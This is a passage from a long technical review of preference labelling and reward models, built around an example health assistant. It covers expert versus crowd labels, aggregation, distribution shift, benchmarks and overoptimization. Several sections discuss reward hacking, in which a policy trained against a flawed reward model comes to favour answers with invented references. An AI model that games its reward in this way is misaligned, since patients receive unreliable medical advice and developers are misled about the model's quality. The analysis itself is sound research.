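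The 9.2% doesn't by itself show that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Suppose all four labellers came from the same population, never called a tie and made random errors on 18% of labels. When the two labellers in each group agreed with each other, the groups would still contradict each other about 9% of the time, because sometimes both members of a group make the same mistake. To rule out random error as the explanation, Jha would have to show that two groups drawn from the same pool contradict each other less often.

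The average results give better evidence of a real difference between expert and crowd labels, though a small one. Jha ranked the six language models that had written the answers, once with expert labels and once with crowd labels. Switching to crowd labels changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so chance alone would typically produce shifts of about one point. The ranking was the same on both datasets. Jha warns that this was partly luck, because two of the models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance of at least one changing rank would have been 86%.

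A developer comparing two clearly different versions of the health assistant might therefore reach the same conclusion with either group. Jha suspects that reward models are more vulnerable because they train on individual labels, but did not test this. With enough similar pairs, only consistent differences between the groups should affect a reward model.

Jha also tested whether three open-weight language models agreed more with experts or with crowdworkers. On pairs where a model gave the same verdict in both answer orders, its agreement with the crowd's majority was 3.7 to 6.9 points higher than with the experts'. Over all the pairs tested, the preprint's main measure, the difference was 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the three models the margin of error reached zero. All three agreed more with the crowd, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Jha suggests that the models may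 have picked up crowdworkers' preferences in training, but had no information about that training to check. If the difference is real, the labelling model's own preferences will shift the labels slightly towards the crowd's standard, which might suit a developer who wants the majority's view but would make the labels a less accurate record of the physician's judgement.

### Expert writers and ordinary readers

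Experts and general readers can reach opposite verdicts on literary writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words, and gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same task. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work.

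The models first worked from instructions and examples in a prompt. In a second condition, the researchers trained GPT-4o on an author's complete works. An odds ratio above 1 in the table means readers thought the AI passages were better written. Kappa measures agreement within each group, corrected for chance.

| | Expert writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models: odds ratio | 0.13 | 1.82 |
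| Prompted models: kappa | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Trained on the author's books: odds ratio | 1.87 | 5.42 |
| Trained on the author's books: kappa | 0.67 | 0.12 |

When prompted models wrote the AI passages, a perfect copy of the experts' judgement would have favoured the human passages, while general readers as a group slightly favoured the AI ones. General readers chose the AI passage between 50% and 62% of the time, depending on the model, and hardly agreed with one another. Many sided with the experts on any given pair. No reader judged the same pair twice, so the low agreement may reflect varied tastes, as the researchers expected, or careless reading.

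*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analyses the reasons readers gave, apparently in the same experiment. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and how easy a passage was to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, the inner life of characters and specific devices such as imagery. General readers might notice these things too if taught to, but the study didn't test this.

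An expert's considered view may also differ from the choice recorded in the dataset. When 21 of the experts learned in interviews that they had preferred AI passages to human ones, some questioned the criteria they had used, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

The results don't apply directly to health answers, where facts about doses and warning signs give patients and physicians more to agree on. They are more relevant to an answer's style. The experts and general readers preferred the same passages once the model had trained on an author's books, so whether an expert's preferences match a population's can depend on the model that writes the answers.

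### What a single score does with a mixed population

Suppose the developer also collects labels from patients and trains one reward model on all the labels. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and every pair of answers compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such mixed labels ranks answers by their Borda count. The Borda count is an old voting rule that ranks answers by how often they beat the alternatives, on average.

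The Borda count needn't pick the majority's favourite. Suppose patients rank short, medium and long answers to a question about back pain. If 55% rank them short, medium, long and the other 45% rank them medium, long, short, the medium answer wins the Borda count even though most patients prefer the short one.

| Answer | Beats short | Beats medium | Beats long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | | 55% | 55% | 55.0% |
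| Medium | 45% | | 100% | 72.5% |
| Long | 45% | 0% | | 22.5% |

Most patients prefer the short answer to either of the others, but the reward model gives the medium answer the highest score. Without the long answer in the data, the short answer would have scored higher than the medium one, although every patient thinks the long answer is worse than the medium one. When a developer adds many synthetic answers to a dataset, the choice of answers can therefore change whose preference the reward model favours, even if every label is correct.

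The score doesn't measure how strongly people feel either. In the earlier headache example, 80% of people prefer the answer without the kidney paragraph, so the reward model scores it log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 higher, no matter how much the other 20% need the warning. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example of a college-admissions assistant. Most of its users come from well-off families and have little interest in a grant for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. The harm to poorer students is much greater than the small inconvenience other users avoid.

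The ranking by score matches the ranking by average strength of feeling if people's opinions of every answer vary in the same way, independently and without an unusual pattern. Random error could plausibly vary like this, but opinions of the kidney paragraph are less likely to, because it matters a great deal to one group and hardly at all to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average strength of feeling from choices alone, even with unlimited data.

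A reward model trained only on labels that imitate the physician's judgement avoids this problem because it has only one person's ranking to learn, but the patients' own preferences then have no influence. On the headache question, she may protect the minority better than a majority vote would, but if she likes long answers, she may override what all the patients prefer on back pain.

### Keeping the disagreement in the data

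Developers can also keep the information lost in a single label. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank recommend planning a preference dataset like a survey. The developer names the target population, recruits people from each part of it and adjusts the weights if some groups are missing. The developer then publishes every person's labels instead of a majority vote. This costs more than hiring a physician, but it would let the developer check the physician's choices against those of other groups, such as patients with kidney disease.

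A reward model can then represent the spread of opinion about an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single one. In one version the distribution has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(a beats b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If an answer's mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 2, some people love it and others object strongly. A cautious developer might prefer an answer with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, by ranking answers on a score near the bottom of each distribution instead of on the mean.

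They tested this on a public dataset in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no indication in the training data of which was which. They then tested the trained reward models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts. A distributional model that ranked answers by the bottom 1% of the distribution did so for 13.4%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement depended on ranking by the bottom 1%, since the same distributional model scored the harmful answer higher for 32.1% of the prompts when it ranked answers by the mean.

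Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can recognise pairs on which people disagree. Ordinary models were slightly worse than guessing at separating contested pairs from agreed ones, even when they were trained on every labeller's choice instead of the majority's. On MultiPref, a distributional model scored 0.615 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, compared with 0.438 for an ordinary model trained on the same labels. This is a clear improvement with no loss of accuracy, but the distributional model would still miss many contested pairs.

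Language models used as judges have a similar weakness. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When people disagreed over whether an assistant should refuse a request, the judge favoured the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Synthetic labels from such a judge would hide these disagreements and, in the refusal cases, be biased towards compliance.

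Saravanan and colleagues' result implies that a distributional model trained on one anonymous label per pair can't distinguish people who disagree from people who are careless. The model also needs labels from the population, because if all the labels copy the physician, the spread shows at most how much her own judgements vary.

The most detailed option is to predict each person's choice separately. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that this may not require many labels from each user. General reward models predicted participants' clear preferences only 58.8% of the time on average, while a small model using 12 features of the two answers, such as whether they made unwarranted personal assumptions, reached 72.8%. The small model was trained without labels from the people it was tested on, so it must have learned something they had in common with the other participants. To that extent,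 the other participants' labels could stand in for theirs.

The developer of the health assistant could similarly look for where the physician and patients agree. Patients would judge a random sample of the pairs the physician has labelled, rating safety, clarity and length separately, and some would judge the same pairs again a few weeks later. If patients consistently disagree with her only about length, the developer can extend her labels on safety and clarity and collect labels on length from patients.

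## Whether the reward model holds up on unfamiliar prompts and answers

Even if patients share the physician's standard for safety and clarity, and the synthetic labels match her judgement on the subjects she labelled, the reward model can still rank answers wrongly when a prompt or answer is unlike its training pairs. Developers usually measure its accuracy on a fixed set of test pairs. They can run this test before training a policy, when no policy has yet adapted its answers to the reward model's weaknesses.

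### What can change between training and use

A distribution shift is a difference between the material a model trained on and the material it later has to judge. The health assistant could face several.

| What changes | In the training pairs | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Coughs and back pain in adults | Doses for infants |
| Difficulty | A patient who takes one drug | A patient who takes six |
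| Source of the answers | An older model with obvious mistakes | A newer model with subtle ones |
| Language | English | Portuguese |
| What the user wants | A short answer | Full detail for a nurse |

Real use often combines them, as when a nurse asks in Portuguese about an infant's dose.

The right answer changes if the user wants something different. When a user wants detail, the reward model has to detect that from the prompt and rank the longer answer higher. In the other cases, the physician's standard stays the same, and the reward model only has to apply it to new material.

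A reward model can misjudge answers from a newer model even if the prompts never change. If it learned mainly from obvious errors, it may be unable to pick the better of two polished answers when one gives the right dose at the wrong interval.

### More pairs without more expert judgement

A developer worried about infants' doses can have the labelling model compare another 10,000 pairs on that subject. The reward model will then have been trained on such prompts, but the physician will still have judged none of them. The labels depend on how the labelling model generalises from her verdicts on adults and on what it had already learned about infants.

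The extra pairs can help or hurt, depending on whether the labelling model's errors are random or systematic. Suppose it agrees with the physician on 60% of pairs about infants' doses. If its errors are random, each label is worth 0.04 of a clean one by the earlier rule, so the 10,000 pairs are worth about 400 clean labels and the reward model should improve. But suppose the errors are systematic, because the labelling model picks answers that base the dose on age and the physician picks those that base it on weight. A reward model trained without these pairs might have agreed with her 70% of the time, by giving higher scores to answers that name warning signs. Training on the 10,000 pairs would lower that agreement towards 60%.

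A test on held-back synthetic pairs would repeat the same error, so only the physician's verdicts on infants' doses would reveal the problem.

### Learning from labels worse than the model could give

In 2023, OpenAI researchers studied whether a model trained on flawed labels learns the flaws or the judgement behind them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model directly on correct labels to find its ceiling. They then calculated how much of the gap the larger model recovered:

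share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy. If the small supervisor scores 65%, the ceiling is 75% and the student scores 66%, the student has recovered 10% of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the typical share was about 25%. Adding a loss term that favored the student's confident predictions over the supervisor's labels raised it to nearly 80%.

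Students did much worse at reward modelling than on the language tasks. On the comparisons OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models, they usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, apparently because it had started to learn the supervisor's errors. Training a series of gradually larger models, each on the previous one's labels, helped on chess puzzles but not on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues left open why preferences were harder than the language tasks.

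Two changes helped. The researchers first trained the student to continue the text of the conversations and answers, without labels showing which answers people preferred, and this raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. When they also stopped training at the point where accuracy on correct labels was highest, the share reached 30% to 40%. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, because their experiment assumes that nobody has correct labels at that stage. A developer who has kept back some of the physician's verdicts can use them as correct labels to decide when to stop.

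Another experiment suggests using trusted labels at the end of training. On some of the language tasks, the researchers used correct labels to fit a linear classifier to the model's internal representations, and it was 72% accurate. When they first trained the model on weak labels and then fitted the classifier in the same way, accuracy rose to 78%. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on the weak labels had made the right distinction easier to find, even though many of those labels were wrong. A developer could similarly train on the synthetic pairs and then fit the last layer to the physician's labels, though this experiment didn't include preferences.

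These results show that a model can outperform its labels, but studies of this kind mostly test the model on examples from the same source as its training data, so the results don't show that it performs well on unfamiliar material.

### From easy problems to hard ones

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested whether reward models transfer to harder problems. They used competition mathematics problems graded from 1 to 5 in difficulty, and took solutions only from levels 1 to 3. They expected a reward model to transfer better than a policy, reasoning that checking a solution is easier than writing one. Their reward models judged each step of a solution, its final answer, or both.

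A policy with 34 billion parameters wrote up to 1,024 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Each solution counted as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the reward model's score, and this method solved 52.5% of the problems. Plain majority voting among 256 solutions solved at most 46.0%. Sun and colleagues report that the reward models helped especially on levels 4 and 5. A policy with 7 billion parameters solved 34.0% on its own after training against such a reward model, compared with 31.4% after ordinary training on solutions from all five levels.

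The 500 problems cover every difficulty level, so none of these percentages is a success rate on hard problems alone. They also measure how useful the reward model was for finding a correct solution, not its accuracy on pairs. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because each step in a long proof resembles a step in an easy one.

If the reward model has learned from the physician to check one drug against one illness, it may be able to check six drugs in turn. But two drugs that are each safe for the patient can be dangerous together, and preference pairs about single drugs contain no examples of such interactions.

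### Good transfer for the wrong reason

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 distribution shifts to test how reward models generalize. Some results looked very good. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to judge answers to Python programming tasks chose the better answer to 84% of questions about US history. After training on easy visual puzzles, it was right on 75% of much harder ones.

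In further tests, the reward models tended to favour whichever answer had lower perplexity, meaning that a language model could predict its text more easily. Good answers are often the more predictable ones, so a reward model with this tendency can score well on many subjects without understanding the instructions. The researchers therefore wrote cases where the answer that follows the instruction is not the one that sounds more like ordinary human text. In one simplified example, the prompt forbids capital letters and asks for the name of an animal that barks, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary pairs often failed on questions with such offers.

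The GENIES benchmark consists of the 15 hardest shifts. Methods that work with a model's internal representations did better on them than ordinary fine-tuning, but still scored close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15. In another group of shifts, a reward model is trained to tell poor answers from even poorer ones, then tested on choosing between good ones. A developer faces a similar change when a newer model starts writing the answers.

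Their way of scoring transfer is useful for the health assistant. Clymer and colleagues calculate

(S − Z) / T,

where S is accuracy on the new subject after training on the old one, Z is the accuracy of always choosing the more predictable answer, and T is the accuracy the model reaches when it can train on the new subject. Suppose the reward model agrees with the physician on 75% of pairs about infants, T is 90% and Z is 70%. The reward model reaches 83% of what it is capable of, which sounds like success. But the result of the formula is only 0.06, because the model would have done nearly as well without her labels.

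### Moving between preference datasets

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured how far accuracy falls when a reward model moves from one public preference dataset to another. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a small model on half of the original labels, had it label the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the result. They then tested the larger model on new pairs from the same dataset and on the two other datasets in the same category.

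For example, a Llama model trained on weak labels for HelpSteer3 was right on 75.7% of new HelpSteer3 pairs, compared with 74.0% for the small model that had labelled its training data. It was right on only 54.4% of pairs from Anthropic Helpful, an older set of human comparisons.

Le and colleagues separate the loss from changing datasets, which they measure with models trained on original labels, from the further loss from replacing those labels with weak ones. A Llama model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels scores 72.6% on that dataset, and one trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scores 61.0% on it. The change of dataset therefore accounts for about 12 of the 18 points lost, and the weak labels for the rest.

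Moving to a different dataset lowered performance by 5.2 points on average, and weak labels lowered it by another 1.2. If the same holds for the health assistant, the physician's next week would be better spent labelling subjects she hasn't covered than making the labels for familiar subjects more accurate. But the small models in the experiment learned from about 4,000 to 58,000 original labels. A labelling model that starts from her 500 could make more mistakes, in which case weak labels would lower performance by more than 1.2 points.

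Part of the 5.2 points may come from differences between labellers rather than a failure of the reward models, because the datasets differ in their labellers as well as their prompts and answers. If Anthropic's labellers liked short answers and HelpSteer3's liked thorough ones, a reward model that had learned HelpSteer3's standard perfectly would still lose points on Anthropic Helpful. This explanation doesn't apply when the physician labels both the training pairs and the test pairs.

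The datasets also give a rough idea of how much accuracy a reward model loses on newer answers. Preferred answers average 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful, which dates from 2022, and 389 in HelpSteer3, which dates from 2025. A Llama model trained on the older dataset scored 67.8% on the newer one, compared with 79.3% for a model trained on the newer one. The 11.5-point gap can't be attributed to the age of the answers alone, but a developer who reuses a reward model for several years should expect some loss of this kind.

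Le and colleagues reduced the damage from weak labels by adding a penalty when training moved the model's internal representations far from their starting point. In the case above, this raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%, about the same as with HelpSteer3's original labels. Across all the moves, it reduced the accuracy lost to weak labels from 1.2 points to 0.2. The penalty didn't always work. A Qwen model trained with it on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below the 59.4% of its much smaller supervisor.

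### Human and synthetic labels on unfamiliar pairs

The same experiments allow a comparison between human and synthetic labels. People labelled HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful, while UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings. These are the accuracies of Llama models trained on each dataset's original labels.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
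|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 (human labels) | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful (human labels) | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4 labels) | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

On each human-labelled dataset, the model trained on GPT-4's labels did better than the model trained on labels from the other group of people, by 3.5 and 3.7 points. The Qwen models ranked the same way, with gaps of 4.4 and 4.6 points. So reward models trained on synthetic labels don't necessarily transfer worse than those trained on human labels.

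The comparison can't show that GPT-4's labels are better, because the datasets differ in much more than who labelled them. UltraFeedback has three times as many training pairs as HelpSteer3 but half as many as Anthropic Helpful. Its prompts and answers may also have more in common with the other two datasets than those two have with each other. For a fair test, the developer could train one reward model on the physician's labels for her 500 pairs and another on the labelling model's own labels for the same pairs, then compare the two on subjects that the 500 pairs don't cover.

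### From one country's law to another's

A model trained in one area of a profession may do well or badly in another, depending on the task. Franzone and colleagues trained legal models on pairs about criminal law in Victoria and general pairs about using retrieved documents, then tested them on questions about US law. The 8-billion-parameter Ministral improved from 54.2% to 70.4% on yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes. On bar exam questions it improved from 56.4% to 60.7%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Two larger Qwen models gained between 0 and 2.6 points.

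Before the extra training, Ministral chose "yes" on almost all the housing questions, so it was right on every question where the correct answer was yes and on 0.3% of those where it was no. Afterwards it was right on 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the "no" questions. It no longer chose "yes" by default and was somewhat able to tell the two apart, but it hadn't necessarily learned much about housing law. Franzone and colleagues think that skill in checking an answer against documents transfers more easily than legal reasoning tied to one country.

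Training on the general pairs alone raised Ministral's accuracy on the Victorian pairs from 59.3% to 67.6%. Training on the original legal pairs alone, with their uneven answer lengths, raised it only to 61.9%. The legal pairs were therefore less useful than general pairs that taught the right skill, although there were also fewer legal pairs. In Driss and colleagues' experiment in the earlier section, by contrast, general comparisons barely helped on science questions until the researchers reweighted them.

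### What high benchmark scores predict

Few developers can collect expert labels on every subject, so many rely on public benchmarks. RewardBench, the first for reward models, covers chat, safety and reasoning. While developing Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and newer benchmarks. Overall, models that scored higher on RewardBench also scored higher on the newer benchmarks. But among the better models, going from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench brought no consistent gain on the others, and some models got worse.

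Two of the newer benchmarks make the choice harder. RM-Bench, from 2024, tests whether a reward model is sensitive to small changes in content but not to differences in style. RewardBench 2, from 2025, requires the reward model to score the best answer above several others and includes very similar answers. The table gives some of the scores Liu and colleagues report.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
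|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.2 | 61.3 | 74.4 |
| OffsetBias, 8 billion | 89.0 | 64.8 | 71.3 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 90.2 | 56.3 | 72.1 |
| Earlier Skywork-Reward, 8 billion | 93.1 | 71.8 | 64.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion (Qwen3) | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 |

The earlier Skywork model beats OffsetBias by 4 points on RewardBench and 7 on RewardBench 2, but loses to it by almost 7 on RM-Bench. The smallest model has the lowest score on RewardBench but beats three much larger ones on RM-Bench. RM-Bench may be more relevant for the health assistant, because a wrong dose is a small change in content that style can easily hide.

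Liu and colleagues also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench use the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. If a developer tries five of them and all five misjudge infants' doses, the cause may be a gap in their shared data.

### Users with other preferences

Most benchmarks assume that one answer is better for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model can adjust to what a user asks for. For each of 1,097 requests, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a model then wrote a new prompt that made that answer the most suitable of the four. In one example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants precise legal wording, while a casual, wordy explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

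The best of the 24 reward models tested, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 in the table above, scored the more suitable answer higher in 70.0% of pairs. It scores 93.7 on RewardBench. No model gave the best of all four answers the highest score more than 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The reward models were also sensitive to wording. Each prompt came in three versions with the same meaning, and the Skywork model ranked the four answers identically for all three in only 58% of cases. A 235-billion-parameter language model prompted to rank the answers directly was almost as accurate on pairs, but its rankings were consistent in only 16% of cases. Of two models built on the same base, a reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and a policy trained with DPO ranked 55.4% correctly. Developers who skip the reward model may therefore find that their policy is poor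 at ranking other answers.

Zhou and Li note that language models wrote all the prompts and answers, and that real users may express themselves differently. The benchmark varies style but not culture or background, and it covers only English, so a score on it can't show how well a reward model would work for a Portuguese speaker. Clymer and colleagues mention that InstructGPT followed Spanish instructions well although its training data contained few of them. That is encouraging, but it concerns a policy writing answers, and a reward model could still misjudge those answers.

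The physician's labels could cause the failure RMGAP tests for. If she prefers the shorter answer in most of her 500 pairs, and none of the prompts asks for detail, the reward model may rank a short answer first even when a nurse has asked for a full explanation. The developer can include some prompts that state what the user wants, and can ask the physician to judge how well each answer suits that user.

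### A test with whole subjects held out

A developer can test how the health assistant's reward model handles unfamiliar questions by training it without whole subjects, such as infants' medicines, pregnancy and skin conditions, and then testing it on them. No pair on these subjects should appear in the expert labels, the synthetic labels or the examples shown to the labelling model. Leaving out random pairs isn't enough, because near-copies of the test questions could remain in the training data. Searching by topic label alone may miss some pairs, since a question about a baby's dose may be filed under fever.

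The physician then labels 200 pairs in each held-out subject and 200 in a familiar one, without seeing anyone else's labels. At five minutes and $20 a label, each subject takes her almost 17 hours and costs $4,000. Some of the answers should come from the newest model the developer plans to use.

If the reward model agrees with her on 75% of the 200 pairs, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 6.0 percentage points.

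Comparisons between subjects are less precise because both figures are uncertain. A fall from 85% on the familiar subject to 75% on a new one is larger than the margin of about 8 points, but a fall from 80% to 75% could be due to chance. Comparing two reward models on the same 200 pairs is more precise. If the models disagree on 15% of the pairs, the margin on the difference in their accuracy is about 5 points.

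The reward model can score lower on a new subject even if it transfers well, because the pairs may be closer calls, on which the physician would contradict herself more often. She can judge 50 of them again a few weeks later to check. The developer should also test a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer answer, and report accuracy separately for pairs where she preferred the longer answer and pairs where she preferred the shorter. Otherwise a fixed habit, like Ministral's habit of answering "yes", could be mistaken for judgement.

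The labelling model should judge the same 200 pairs, because its score helps the developer decide what to do next.

| Labelling model agrees with her | Reward model agrees with her | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | Nothing more on this subject for now |
| 90% | 75% | Add synthetic pairs on the subject |
| 75% | 75% | Collect more of her labels on the subject |
| 75% | 85% | Check the labelling model for systematic errors before using its labels |

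Once the developer has used the 200 pairs to choose between reward models or to add training data, those pairs no longer give a fair estimate for that subject, and she has to label new ones for the next test. Even a fresh random set is a poor test of rare dangers. If one pair in 100 contains a dangerous dose, a random sample of 200 will include two such pairs on average, and 13% of samples will include none. Testing whether the reward model catches dangerous doses requires a separate set of pairs chosen because they contain one.

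## What happens when a model is trained against the reward

A test on held-out subjects uses answers the developer collected in advance. Once training starts, the policy writes new answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring ones more common. An answer that the reward model badly overrates can therefore become common even if the policy rarely wrote it before training.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the health assistant's answers supports a dose with invented references, and the reward model gives these answers its highest scores. A test on 200 random pairs will probably miss them. But if the assistant writes 150 answers to each question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, 14% of the answers kept will have invented references. With 1,000 answers per question, the share rises to 63%.

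Random errors cause a milder problem. Suppose the physician's ratings follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the reward model's score is her rating plus an unrelated error that follows the same curve. The reward model then agrees with her on 75% of random pairs. But an answer that scores 3 points above average is only 1.5 points better by her rating, on average, because part of a high score is usually error. Her rating still rises with the score, but more slowly. It would fall only if the reward model's errors got worse as the policy moved away from the answers in the training pairs.

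### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 comparisons instead. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them, then optimised a policy against the smaller models and treated the large model's score as the true reward.

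One way to optimise is best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. To measure how far this moves the policy from its starting point, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

R(d) = d(a − b × d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and its training data. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results with n up to 60,000.

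The next table uses invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| d | Answers to choose from (n) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | About 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | About 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | About 24 million | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = 2 and has fallen by a quarter at d = 3, where choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six. In the experiments, the smaller reward models' scores kept rising past the peak, so they could not be used to decide when to stop.

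For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting formula was R(d) = d(a − b × log d), with different constants. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n before the true reward peaked, so a distance that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The true reward peaked higher with larger reward models. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

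Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty in the usual training objective only had the effect of stopping training earlier, since the true reward at any given distance from the starting policy was about the same with or without it. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. Methods that skip the reward model, such as DPO, also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them too, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward.

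Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out any difference between the labels and what people want. With synthetic labels this difference could be large. The policy can exploit cases where the reward model differs from the labelling model and cases where the labelling model differs from the physician. If the labelling model also gives higher ratings to answers with invented references, its rating will rise along with the reward model's score while the physician's falls. A developer who monitors training with the labelling model would miss that fall.

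### How far a given number of labels can take the policy

Gao and colleagues' reward models of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times didn't. By that standard, the physician's 500 labels would be almost useless for training a reward model directly. However, Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models with at most 3 billion parameters, and later models have learned from fewer labels, as Kim and colleagues' self-labelling experiments showed.

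Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. In a simplified model of the problem, M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K can improve the average reward by no more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward between answers and p is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the limit, and it risks over-optimisation.

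If every answer is relevant to every prompt, the limit is 3.7σ with 500 comparisons and 4.9σ with 100,000, so 200 times as many comparisons raise it by only a third. If one answer in 100 is relevant, the same increase raises the limit from 2.2σ to 3.9σ.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true reward, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The peak true reward grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, but a linear fit in M was poor. For a developer, the exact formula matters less than how quickly the gains shrink as comparisons are added.

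The formula assumes that the labels reflect the true reward. For the health assistant's 100,000 synthetic pairs, that "true reward" is the labelling model's standard, so the limit doesn't measure how much the physician would like the result. The formula also assumes that the developer chooses the pairs before seeing how the policy changes, so it doesn't cover labels collected during training.

### Collecting labels during training

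Developers have collected labels during training for years. In 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* described how Anthropic updated its reward models and policies every week with fresh human feedback.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their own formula. If the policy covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final true reward increases by

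b × d × log k.

Going from one stage to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. Fresh labels wouldn't remove the random errors described earlier, because a new reward model makes those too.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of training with a simulated labeller. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled them, and the researchers trained a much smaller reward model and then the policy. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but remained after the fourth, and for most versions of the method the gains were small after the third.

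Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but lost earlier progress. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so the details may not carry over to current models.

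### Replacing bare scores with written feedback

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how much expert feedback such a process needs if the expert also writes down her reasons. A stronger language model played the expert, writing a detailed critique of each piece of work and then scoring it out of 100.

In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read AI safety research proposals and planned the best first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both settings, the reward came from a grader built on the same model as the policy, so the grader was much weaker than the expert.

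Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which required the expert to assess on the order of 100,000 stories or plans. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They treated these gains as the most that training could achieve and measured what share of them each method recovered with fewer expert scores.

The cheaper methods repeated a cycle:

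1. Train the policy against the grader.
2. Stop, either at a fixed interval or when the expert's scores start to fall.
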